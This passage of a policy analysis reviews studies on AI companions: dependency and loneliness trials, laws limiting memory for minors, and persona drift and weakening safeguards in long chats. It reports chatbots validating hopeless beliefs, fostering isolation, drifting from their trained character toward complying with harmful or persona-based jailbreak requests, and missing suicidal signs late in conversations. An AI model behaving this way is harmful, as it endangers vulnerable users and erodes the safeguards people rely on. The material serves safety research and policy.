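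The topic of conversation also mattered, for some outcomes more than warmth did. Talking about personal matters instead of policy raised reliance by 8.61 points, about three times the effect of warmth. People who talked about personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy, roughly the difference between the 48th and 50th percentiles. But they were no worse off than people who had only a single session. The policy group had improved while the personal group had not, so Kirk and colleagues interpret the difference more as a missed benefit than as harm.

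This result is a problem for any rule that covers only a system's manner, because someone who talks to a chatbot every day about a divorce can come to rely on it even if it simulates no feelings.

### Reading the number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues also fitted one line to each participant's liking scores and another to their separation distress scores, and noted whether each line went up or down.

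| | Distress rose | Distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the model more while liking it less showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. To express how far warmth raised that share, they used the number needed to harm, which epidemiologists define as

NNH = 1 / (risk among the exposed − risk among the unexposed).

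For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more would show the pattern, or about 4.3 more per hundred. For every 11 people who had both a warm model and emotional conversations, about one more would show it than if they had neither, or about 9.1 more per hundred. Real AI companions usually combine warmth and emotional conversation, so the second figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

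Most of the 23.0% would have shown the pattern even without a warm model, so the figure is not the share of users that warmth makes dependent. The odds ratio that Kirk and colleagues report implies that about 21% of people with cold models showed the pattern, compared with about 25% of people with warm ones. The classification also depends only on whether each trend rose or fell, not by how much, so someone who became slightly sadder and enjoyed the model slightly less counts the same as someone who could not stop thinking about it. Some overlap would also occur by chance. Distress rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so if the two had been unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown both.

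"Harm" in the statistic's name therefore means an early warning sign that falls short of emotional dependence. The trial did not follow people after they lost access, and Kirk and colleagues think their results fit displacement of healthier activities better than addiction. The comparison between doses is still worth taking seriously, even if "harm" is loosely defined, because participants were randomly assigned to doses.

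### Other trials

The 21-day experiment with word games in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* lends some support to ITIF's doubts about addiction. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use Replika or play games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. More vulnerable participants, identified by signs including loneliness, low self-esteem and mental health conditions, reported no greater effects than the rest.

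In a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22% of respondents said they had kept using Replika after the study, compared with 62% who had kept playing the word games.

The trial was too small to show much about well-being. With about 78 people in each group, it was likely to detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more, many times larger than the effects Kirk and colleagues could rule out. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. It is unclear whether this is good, because a person who needs someone to talk to "right now" may be about to ring a friend or may feel worse.

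Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted more social connection at the start tended to attribute more human qualities to Replika, and that those people reported larger effects on their relationships with friends and family. The reported effects were mostly positive, but they did not show up on the separate social health scale, so participants may have felt helped by the chatbot without their social lives changing much.

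In a larger trial at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that the voices led to slightly less loneliness and dependence than text. A later version found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

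One weakness of the March analysis is that it adjusted for the time people spent with the chatbot. The engaging voice had increased that time to 6.16 minutes a day, from 4.35 with text. The adjustment compares people who spent equal time, so it matches an average user of the engaging voice with an unusually keen user of text, which undoes part of the randomisation.

Heavier users of the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw other people less and scored higher on emotional dependence, even after adjustment for their starting scores. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this correlation does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, although newspapers took it as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the small drops in loneliness and socialising across all participants came from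 ChatGPT or from the time of year.

The evidence of benefit is also experimental, and some of it comes from longer studies than the 15-minute test that defenders of companions often cite. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that a companion relieved loneliness at each session over a week of daily use, mainly because people felt heard, though the relief did not build up from day to day. It also describes a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion did better than students without it on emotional well-being, loneliness and their sense of connection to the university. That app was built to improve well-being, so the result shows that a companion designed for this purpose can help, but it provides little evidence about the effects of one tuned to keep people talking.

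In another trial that the review covers, people texted daily with either an AI companion or a randomly chosen human peer, and the peer reduced loneliness more. The human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. The comparison still matters for policy, because a companion that reduces loneliness more than watching YouTube may be worth having but may also be a poor substitute for a scheme that puts lonely people in touch with each other.

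### Following real users for a year

Trials last weeks, and their participants mostly did not choose a companion. Studies of existing users have the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Use tended to persist and to become more social. People who used the characters intensively at the start later disclosed more to them and used them more for companionship, regardless of why they first started using the app. Those who kept up intensive use had lower well-being at the second survey. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link between intensive use and lower well-being.

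The effects were small. A person whose initial intensity was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, through continued use. Initial intensity had no other significant link to later well-being.

The order of events is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and current well-being. Their results are equally consistent with users neglecting friends for the app and with users turning to the app after their friends moved away. Dropout adds to the uncertainty, because 63 per cent of the sample did not return, and those who did had started with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who did not. The researchers corrected for such differences statistically, but only for those their model captures.

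In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year to examine whether social chatbot use or loneliness came first. When people used chatbots socially more than before, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

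In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn called the first direction, from loneliness to chatbot use, intuitive and the second, from chatbot use to loneliness, more surprising. The second is also less certain, because it depends on one question, and the paper urges caution about its exploratory analyses. Both may well be real. If so, a bad month could start a cycle where loneliness and chatbot use increase each other.

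Two further studies suggest that much depends on the user. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 people who already had companions and asked 110 of them to chat once a week with a generic chatbot. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions. If a few short sessions with such a chatbot can reproduce someone's view of a companion, part of that view must come from the person. The study had no comparison group of people without companions, so it cannot show how large that part is.

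Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 American and British users into five profiles by how they related to their AI. About 6.5%, or some 30 people, formed the group with the closest bonds. On seven-point scales, this group averaged 6.0 for feeling close and cared for and 2.6 for loneliness, while the most detached group averaged 2.7 and 4.1. This is the opposite of what we would expect if close bonds went with isolation. But the profiles explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness, and users were surveyed only once, so people with fuller social lives may also find it easier to bond with an AI. The strong result for closeness is partly built in, because the profiles were based in part on how in tune users felt with the AI.

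The group closest to its companions was also ambivalent about whether they could feel anything, averaging near the middle of the scale. A deep bond doesn't require a firm belief that the companion has feelings, which is one more reason to doubt that reminders about its nature will weaken the bond.

Findings may appear to conflict partly because studies measure different things. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports on research in *Psychology & Marketing* that linked emotionally skilled companions to both better mental health and weaker offline relationships. Both could be true of the same user, who might, for example, feel calmer after losing touch with a sister they often argued with.

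### Why the results differ

Surveys tend to link companion use with poor well-being, while trials mostly find no effect on it. This difference could arise just because lonely people were more likely to use companions in the first place. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 adults are lonely, that half of the lonely adults and a tenth of the others use a companion, and that the companion has no effect on anyone. A survey would still find that 100 of the 180 users are lonely (56%), compared with 100 of the 820 non-users (12%).

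*The Rise of AI Companions* found that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. The study surveyed them only once, so it cannot show that anything had worsened. Stanford HAI nonetheless reported it under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

Several of these studies adjust for how lonely people were at the start, but this removes only part of the problem. If a man's one close friend moves away in March, he may talk to his AI companion more in April and be lonelier in June. A researcher who adjusted for his loneliness in January would still see heavier use followed by more loneliness, and could wrongly conclude that the companion caused it.

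The trials have a different weakness, which is that they may miss real harm. Ten scheduled minutes a day is just over an hour a week, while users in Sahandi and Banks's sample reported 5.5 hours a week, and some people keep an app open all evening. Trial participants are paid and know that the arrangement will end. Most of them also did not seek out a companion, and if companions mainly harm people who need them, assigning one to everybody else will show little of that harm. The trials may miss benefits too, since a person with plenty of friends has little loneliness to relieve.

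Average effects can also hide rare disasters, such as the deaths that have led to lawsuits. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants used the harm-reporting button only to report technical faults. But even if nobody in a group of 2,000 suffers a serious crisis, the true rate could be as high as 15 in 10,000, or 1,500 crises among a million users. A trial of that size also can't test for rare benefits, such as the one reported by 3% of Replika users in an earlier survey, who said the app had helped keep them from suicide.

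The largest gap in the evidence is age: the trials and the year-long studies recruited adults, while most of the laws on emotional dependence protect only minors. None of these results shows that a ten-year-old becomes dependent more easily than the average British adult, though that may be true and a legislature could reasonably assume it.

### What each view can claim

People who would leave the choice to users can point out that no trial has found that companionship lowers average well-being, that short-term relief from loneliness is among the better-supported findings, and that most people assigned a companion soon stopped using it. The result on future intentions is harder to reconcile with their position, because it supports the critics' claim that the product helps create the wish to keep using it.

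Experimental evidence now supports the central premise behind rules against cultivating dependence, that a provider's design choices change how attached people become. If the KIDS Act proposal is read as counting cases across a whole population, 4.3 more people per hundred would mean 4,300 more cases among every 100,000 users. But those would be cases of a warning sign in adults, and no one has yet shown how many go on to become dependent. The trial also gives little support for the strictest rules. People relied on cold models too, and relied on them more when they talked about personal matters, so removing every expression of warmth would leave much of the reliance in place while removing something that people enjoy.

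A part of the trial that has received less attention supports the third view, that providers owe continuing care. After twenty short conversations with a research chatbot, many people felt some sadness at losing it and gave up time to say goodbye. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A provider that responds to worries about dependence by making companions abruptly cold could therefore hurt the users it means to protect. But these people were at the end of a paid study, and the sadness they reported was mostly moderate, so the trial cannot show how losing a companion after two years would affect someone.

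### A trial that could decide between them

The most useful study would randomise people who already want a companion into three groups. Researchers could recruit new and existing users of a real app, including lonely ones. One group would keep the companion unchanged, the second would have its relationship-seeking behaviour gradually reduced, and the third would keep the unchanged companion and also have regular contact with a human peer. Reducing the behaviour avoids exposing anyone to more of the suspected cause, but participants would have to agree to it in advance because some people are attached to their companion as it is.

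The study would need to run for a year and use diaries or phone data to record time spent with other people as it happened. It would also need to measure loneliness, well-being and whether people who tried to cut down their use succeeded. Detecting a rise from 21% to 25% in a warning sign would take about 1,500 people in each group at the end, and about 4,000 at the start if people dropped out at the rate seen in the Character.AI study. Only a provider could easily do this, since it controls the companion's warmth and already has the users, but outside researchers would have to hold the data for anyone to trust the answer.

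If people with the cooler companion saw more of their friends and felt better, there would be a strong case for limiting warmth by law, for adults as well as children. If they did no better and missed the old companion, there would be a strong case for leaving the choice to users. The result could also depend on the person, with lonely users losing comfort and others gaining time. A uniform rule would then work badly, and a provider would have to notice how each user was doing, as the duty of care requires.

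Such a trial is unlikely to enrol ten-year-olds. For them, the best evidence may come from differences between state laws. New York's and Connecticut's limits on companions for minors both take effect on 1 January 2027, while many other states will have nothing comparable. Researchers who start surveying teenagers in both groups of states before then could later compare changes in the teenagers' loneliness and time with friends.

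## Does memory across sessions endanger users or protect them?

Memory can make a companion seem to know the user, as when it asks about yesterday's argument or brings up a favourite song. The same memory may also show that a child wrote about suicide last night, and a system without it could miss what the child means this morning. Roeingh calls this the memory paradox. The European Commission and New York's legislature both want to limit memory for minors, but only the Commission's proposal makes an exception for safety.

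### What the laws restrict

Article 14(1)(b) of the KIDS Act proposal would stop companions and general chatbots from using a minor's earlier conversations in later ones by default. The rule also covers analysis derived from those conversations, so a provider that deleted the chats still could not rely on a profile drawn from them that describes the child as anxious and fond of praise. According to Roeingh, Recital 32 justifies the rule on the grounds that memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns of interaction over time. An exception allows reuse where safety requires it, which would presumably cover the child who wrote about suicide.

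The words "by default" imply that someone may turn memory on. The proposal already lets parents decide whether a child can use these systems, and if they control memory too, the protection will depend on how well they understand it. Galissaire reports that only 32% of the French parents surveyed felt well enough supported to help their children with generative AI. Parents also underestimated how much children used it. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% reported using general-purpose tools at least weekly, while parents' estimates put the figure at 26%.

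The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) restricts features that use information about a user's health or well-being, or "matters personal to the user", if the user gave it more than twelve hours ago or in any previous session. The restriction has no exception for safety.

The consultant Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the statute does not define a session. Suppose a boy writes at ten in the evening that he wants to die, closes the app and opens it again at seven the next morning. If closing the app ended the session, the companion is not allowed to use what he wrote; otherwise, it can use it until ten that morning. Brinsa also cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. The law might bar the chatbot from using the earlier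 conversation to warn her.

Both rules limit how a system uses information, not whether the provider stores it. New York's covers only health and personal matters, so a tutoring bot could probably still take into account that a pupil got stuck on fractions last week, which the KIDS Act default would rule out. New York's rule also covers only information "acquired from the user", so the system could probably use the allergy if a parent had typed it into a settings page.

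Supporters of the law see memory as part of the simulated bond. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) lists user data alongside personification and emotional engagement as ways in which chatbots simulate companionship. New York's 2025 companion law, which stays in force, requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and direct users to crisis services, according to the New York State Senate's summary. An operator can do that using only the user's latest message if that message is alarming by itself. When a message is alarming only in light of earlier ones, it is unclear whether a background monitor that reads last night's chat counts as a companion feature that "uses" it. The attorney general could issue rules to clarify this.

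China's Measures let companions draw on past conversations and give users control over the stored data. According to Latham & Watkins' summary of Article 16, users can copy, delete and otherwise manage their chat history and other interaction data. Providers must encrypt the data, control access to it, and have the user's explicit consent or a legal basis to share it with third parties. These rules help protect users from a careless or greedy company. They do less about dependence, because someone attached to a companion has little wish to delete the history that makes it familiar.

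### What the UK trial found about memory

Kirk and colleagues tested whether memory makes people more attached to a model. In the trial that also varied warmth, they gave half of the participants a model with access to their earlier chats. Participants noticed the difference, rating how much the model remembered at 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without, on a scale from 0 to 100. Yet memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model, or on their emotional and social health. It improved some markers of the relationship, but its effects on attachment were mostly null.

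Memory moved people 2.98 points toward seeing the model as a friend instead of a tool, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 5.50. Warmth moved them almost five times as far. Memory also made AI seem more conscious to them, by 4.53 points, compared with 11.01 for warmth.

Another result may explain why memory added so little. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold one did. A warm manner can apparently make people feel that the model knows them, even without memory.

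This weakens the case for banning memory as a way to prevent attachment. A provider could follow Article 14(1)(b) exactly, keep its model warm, and still have many young users who felt that the companion knew them. But the trial has little bearing on the reasons in recital 32. It did not examine what happens when a company accumulates years of confidences, or whether a girl's belief that her classmates hate her becomes harder to shake when a companion keeps returning to it.

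Four weeks may also be too short to show what memory does. Participants talked to the model for at most three and a half hours in total, less than a typical week's use in Sahandi and Banks's survey. Half of them debated UK policy, which gave the model few intimate details to bring up later. The results average over both topics and every level of warmth, so they could hide a larger effect of memory when a warm model discusses personal problems, as companions usually do. The trial measured the effect of topic on several attachment scales to within about two points either way. Memory also split participants in half, so its margin of error is probably similar, and a null result could hide an effect of perhaps four points. All the participants were adults.

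There is even less evidence on whether memory protects users. Crises are too rare for a trial of 2,000 people to show whether memory helps a system respond to them. But companion users may need protection more than other teenagers do. In the French survey, 50% of regular users of AI companions reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers. Galissaire warns that this may be because unhappy teenagers are more likely to turn to companions. Even so, a companion without memory would be unable to keep track of distress in a group that often experiences it.

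### A design with two stores

A provider could try to keep the protection and drop much of the intimacy by using two separate stores. The relational store would hold what makes a companion seem like a friend, while the safety store would hold short notes about danger, which the companion itself could not read. The time limits in the table are only examples, since no study shows how long a safety note should be kept.

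| | Safety store | Relational store |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Signs of suicide risk, abuse or disordered eating; serious allergies | Names, quarrels, jokes, favourite songs, what comforts the user |
| Form | A category, date, severity and the help offered, without the user's words | Summaries and quotations |
| What reads it during a chat | A separate monitor | The companion |
| People with access | The user; trained staff in an emergency | The user |
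| Expiry for minors | 30 days after the last sign of risk; allergies stay until the user or a parent removes them | End of the session |
| Expiry for adults | The same | When the user deletes it, or after a year without use |
| Uses the provider rules out | Advertising, notifications, rewards, model training | Advertising |

Suppose the boy wrote on Tuesday night that he wanted to die because his girlfriend had left him. The software records "suicidal thoughts, severe, Tuesday, crisis line shown" in the safety store. It puts the girlfriend's name and the story of the break-up in the relational store and deletes them when the session ends. On Wednesday, he writes that he has given his guitar to his cousin. The companion interprets this as generosity, but the monitor checks the message against Tuesday's note and instructs the companion to ask whether he is safe and to show the crisis line again.

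Some invented numbers show how much the note helps. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is in acute danger on a given day, but one in ten of those who wrote about suicide the night before. Suppose also that people in danger are 20 times as likely as others to mention giving away something they treasure. The message then multiplies the odds of danger by 20:

- without the note, 1/999 × 20 ≈ 0.02, a probability of about 2%
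- with the note, 1/9 × 20 ≈ 2.2, a probability of about 69%.

A monitor without the note would have to ignore the guitar or raise about 50 false alarms for every correct one.

The design would probably fit the KIDS Act's safety exception. In New York, its legality would depend on how the attorney general or a court treats the monitor, so a cautious operator might leave out the safety store and lose the protection it offers.

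### What still leaks between the stores

If the boy shares news about a guitar and the companion asks whether he is safe, he will guess that the system has kept what he said on Tuesday. He may feel cared for, which strengthens the bond, or he may feel watched and stop confiding. The provider could instead put the question in a plain panel outside the chat, so that it doesn't come from the companion, but he might close the panel without reading it.

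Sorting is a harder problem, because the most useful safety information is often intimate. If a girl writes that she cuts herself when her mother drinks, a note that records only self-harm leaves out the mother's drinking, which a helper would most need to know about. Loneliness could go in either store, because it is a risk factor and also the information a companion would use to tell her that it missed her. A provider that profits from return visits has a reason to label as much as possible "safety", and the exception in Article 14(1)(b) could then leave the rule with little effect. A closed list of categories, with outside auditors checking a sample of the notes, would limit this, but it would miss dangers that nobody had thought to list.

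A companion can also draw on recent messages without using either store, because they remain in the prompt when a chat thread stays open for months. The provider therefore has to end sessions after a fixed time. New York's twelve-hour limit does this for personal information and is probably the best-drafted part of the clause.

If the provider also trains its model on users' conversations, deleting a note or a chat does not remove what the model has already learned from it. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes a similar conflict between EU data protection law and the way developers train these models.

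### Privacy, inspection and correction

The safety store would be small, but it would list users who have been suicidal, abused or ill. Leaving out users' own words limits what a thief or a curious employee could learn, but the list could still do harm. Users will also supply plenty of personal information for the other store. In the UK trial, comfort with sharing such information averaged 68.2 out of 100 and was high whichever model people had, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 41.9 and 49.5. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* argues that providers funded by advertising have an incentive to extract intimate data because it makes their advertising more valuable. Staff who work on advertising or retention should therefore have no access to either store.

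China's Measures let parents receive safety alerts and view summaries of a child's usage. This helps when a parent can do something about the problem, but a child who is afraid of her father may be worse off if he learns what she has told the companion. An alert that states the danger but not its cause would reduce that risk. The provider could also let her choose another adult to receive the alert.

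EU data protection law already gives people rights to see, correct and erase data about them. BEUC, which based its report partly on tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, finds that these rights are hard to put into practice with companions. The right to correct data matters because software makes mistakes about what people mean. If a girl writes a story about an orphan, her companion may record that her own mother has died and offer condolences a week later. She should be able to change or delete that entry in the relational store at once.

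Immediate deletion is riskier in the safety store, because users who intend to harm themselves may want the notes gone. Under China's rules, a user who deletes last night's chat might also delete the provider's best evidence that it should call the user's emergency contact. But it would be wrong to keep notes that users can't challenge. If the software mistakes a figure of speech for a suicidal thought, a user could see crisis messages for a month. A reasonable compromise would let users read and dispute every note, have a trained person review each dispute within a day, and otherwise let notes expire on schedule.

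The wording of a saved note matters because the user may be in distress when he reads it, or someone else may be holding his phone. "You told us Tuesday was very hard, and we'll keep this note until 10 April" is kinder than a risk score. The page that shows the note should also list what the app does not keep, because warm models seem personalised even without memory. A girl who wrongly thinks her companion app has saved her peanut allergy has no reason to mention it again.

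## Can a companion's character and safeguards be kept consistent?

A saved note about last night's crisis helps only if the companion still acts on it properly, this morning and a year from now. Users also expect to find the character they talked to yesterday. Four things would have to stay the same:

- within a conversation, a companion that was calm and honest at eight in the evening should still be so at midnight
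- across sessions, it should treat a user on Friday much as it did on Monday, and still know that his wife died in March
- across model versions, it should stay recognisable when the provider replaces the underlying model
- its safeguards should hold, so that a message about suicide gets as good a response at message 500 as at message 5.

A provider can keep a companion consistent in some ways but not others. Freezing the model prevents unexpected changes from new versions, but it doesn't stop the character from drifting during a long conversation. A new model may handle crises better but sound like a different character.

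### Which traits should stay fixed

A companion that belittles its user every day is consistent but harmful, and making its character more stable would only make the harm more consistent. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, had a language model play six people in suicidal crisis and collected 960 conversations of 20 turns with deployed chatbots. A second model counted harmful behaviours, such as validating hopeless beliefs or taking the place of human contact. Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 instances per conversation, compared with 5.0 for four general assistants. Both companion apps did harm whether the simulated user had vague thoughts of suicide or a plan. On Character.AI the team tested a best friend, a therapist and a bully, and all three were in the most harmful group.

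Assistants also differed from one another, with Grok 4.3 averaging 12.0 instances, GPT-5.5 averaging 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaging 1.4. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harm, but a model applied them, so the large gaps are more reliable than the exact counts.

A provider should keep only the traits that protect the user constant: honesty about being an AI, the response to a crisis, and a refusal to use guilt or secrecy. Humour, formality and pace should be free to vary, because a companion that usually jokes with a user ought to stop when, for example, his father dies.

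### Why a companion drifts

Persona drift is unintended change in a companion's character or conduct, over a conversation or across sessions. One cause is the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. If a user and companion exchange 5,000 tokens a day, roughly 3,500 words, a 128,000-token window fills in about 26 days. After that, each new day's text displaces the oldest day's. After two years, the window holds only the latest 3.5% of the 3.65 million tokens exchanged. Many companions have much smaller windows. At the same pace, a heavily used free Xoul.AI account would lose the morning's messages by night.

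The character instruction stays in every prompt, but its influence can fade. A 500-token instruction makes up 10% of a 5,000-token prompt but only 0.4% of a full 128,000-token window. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the model attends less to its instructions as other text accumulates. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), that experiment had LLaMA-2-70B, a now outdated model, talk to itself. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that newer models from several developers also drift in long coding sessions, although some drifted almost at once and one barely drifted.

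To save space, software often replaces old conversation with a summary, and later summaries build on earlier ones. If each weekly summary keeps 90% of the details in the previous one, about 35% remain after ten weeks. A summary might record that a man quarrelled with his brother but omit that they made up. Summarising may also leave drift in the character's manner uncorrected. In *ContextEcho*, compressing the earlier text did not reliably undo drift, but inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens restored more of the assistant's usual manner in all 23 models tested.

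Memory search can also mislead a companion, because software often picks stored memories that resemble the latest message. A man who is nervous about his brother's wedding may get a reply shaped by notes on his own divorce. Even relevant memories can do harm. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) warns that memory can support delusions from one conversation to the next. If a companion agreed on Monday that the neighbours were spying on a user, that agreement may be in its prompt on Tuesday.

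A companion's character also shifts with the user's tone, because training favours replies that people like, and agreeing is often the easiest way to please an angry user. The character tends to drift back towards the manner the model learned in training as well. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed sarcastic and cold personas over 100 turns. The sarcastic ones became less hostile, especially on DeepSeek and GPT models, and the cold ones became warmer and more human-like on all three models tested.

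A provider that instructs its companion to be reserved, so as not to encourage dependence, may find it confiding in users again after a few hours of conversation. Few users would complain about the kinder tone. Steering the model's activations, as Kirk and colleagues did, may keep the companion reserved more reliably than an instruction.

### Measuring character inside the model

Reading transcripts reveals drift only after it has reached the user. Researchers can also look for it in the model's activations. A persona vector represents one trait, such as flattery. To find it, they prompt the model to show the trait in some replies and avoid it in others, average the activations *h* in each group, and subtract:

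*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without the trait)

Projecting the activations from a new reply onto *v* gives a number for how strongly the reply leans towards the trait. If a companion's replies average 2 on the flattery vector in January and 5 in June, its character has shifted towards flattery, even if no single reply looks wrong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists monitoring among the uses of persona vectors, along with suppressing unwanted traits.

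Chen and colleagues, including Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, introduced persona vectors in 2025. They showed that the vectors can detect changes in a model's character caused by further training, and proposed steering the model during training to prevent such changes. A provider could use the vectors to compare a new model's character with the old one's before releasing it.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from single traits to whole characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions. For each model, they calculated the assistant axis by subtracting its average activations across the roles from its average activations as the normal assistant. A high projection onto this axis means the model is behaving like the assistant its developer trained, and a low one means it has slipped into another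 character.

Next, the team had other models play users, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed within their normal range during coding and writing help, but moved well outside it during therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. One message of the kind that caused drift described a pottery class where the user's hands shook too badly to work. Such a message would be ordinary for a companion, so the conversations companions are meant for are among those that move a model furthest from its trained character.

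Some of the characters a model can slip into are harmful. In one simulated conversation, Qwen 3 32B told an increasingly isolated user "I will be with you forever" and missed a possible allusion to suicide. The team also tested for harm more systematically, measuring where a model sat on the axis after one turn and then making a harmful request. Models very rarely complied when they were near the assistant end, and complied more often the further they were from it, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

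The drift may be easier to reverse than it sounds. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, and Lu and colleagues conclude that it matters more than the model's previous position. A practical question tends to bring the model back, but someone who spends an hour confiding in a companion may never ask one.

To hold a model steady, the team used activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a floor, τ:

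*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the assistant axis, scaled to length one, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection. With a floor of 10, the formula leaves a projection of 12 unchanged and raises a projection of 7 to 10. In tests with prompts that use a persona to get round a model's rules, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%. With capping, Qwen still comforted the isolated user but also encouraged contact with other people.

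Capping suits a general assistant better than a companion, because the axis measures distance from an assistant and many companions are meant to be unlike one. In one of the three models, "romantic" was among the roles furthest from the assistant. A floor set for an assistant could weaken the character a user chose, although a capped Qwen still played an assigned role while refusing or redirecting unethical requests. A companion provider would probably do better to hold a few protective traits steady, using a persona vector for each, and let the others vary. The provider would need access to the model's activations, which a company that rents its model from another usually lacks. The team did not run tests on frontier models or with real users.

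### Safeguards at message 500

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later.

The broadest measurement comes from Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They inserted 400 statements, some of which expressed suicidal thoughts, at different points in real and synthetic therapy transcripts, and asked 49 models and eight clinicians to identify the suicidal ones. In every model family, F1 scores fell when the statements came later in the conversation. The clinicians scored 0.86 out of 1 both at the start and after 200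 turns. Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models still identified suicidal statements better than the clinicians did at 200 turns.

The team then extended its tests of the twelve best models to 1,500 turns and found that the content of the earlier conversation mattered as well as its length. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the lost performance in therapy conversations, but only 38% where the earlier text was adversarial. A provider can repeat instructions easily, without the user noticing any change in the companion.

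Recognising one suicidal statement is easier than noticing that several small remarks together suggest a user is at risk. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers on scripts in which a user asks for everyday help. The user also mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse in passing. One version puts all five signs in the 21st message, and the other spreads them out, one every five messages. The table shows how often the 21st reply met the support workers' standard.

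| Model | All five signs at once | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Both versions were the same length, and 21 turns fit easily into a modern context window, so neither length nor lost text explains the gap. The models seem to have responded mainly to the latest remark. The support workers, by contrast, lowered their expectations in only one case.

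Many of the failing replies were too mild. When the signs were spread out, GPT-5.5 still suggested some form of support in 71% of conversations, but the standard usually required something firmer. Grok 4.3 failed outright more often, ignoring the distress in 57% of conversations. Peart and colleagues tested the models without the instructions, classifiers and memory that a finished product adds, so ChatGPT itself may do better than GPT-5.5 did here. The much smaller drop for the two Claude models suggests that the weakness is avoidable. Their drop may have been smaller because Anthropic asks Claude in its guidelines to volunteer information a user would want, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

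A longer record can also help a model acknowledge risk. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), people posed as fictional clients and revealed one risk factor after another to chatbots. According to Peart and colleagues, the chatbots became more likely to acknowledge the risk after several disclosures. Those clients talked openly about things like a past suicide attempt, while the user in Peart and colleagues' paper mostly wanted help with dinner and messages to friends.

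OpenAI reports progress both in handling long conversations and in recognizing scattered warning signs. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. At 95% reliability, someone who had ten such conversations would face about a 40% chance of at least one failure, if failures were independent. The test cases were unusually hard, so the risk in ordinary use should be lower.

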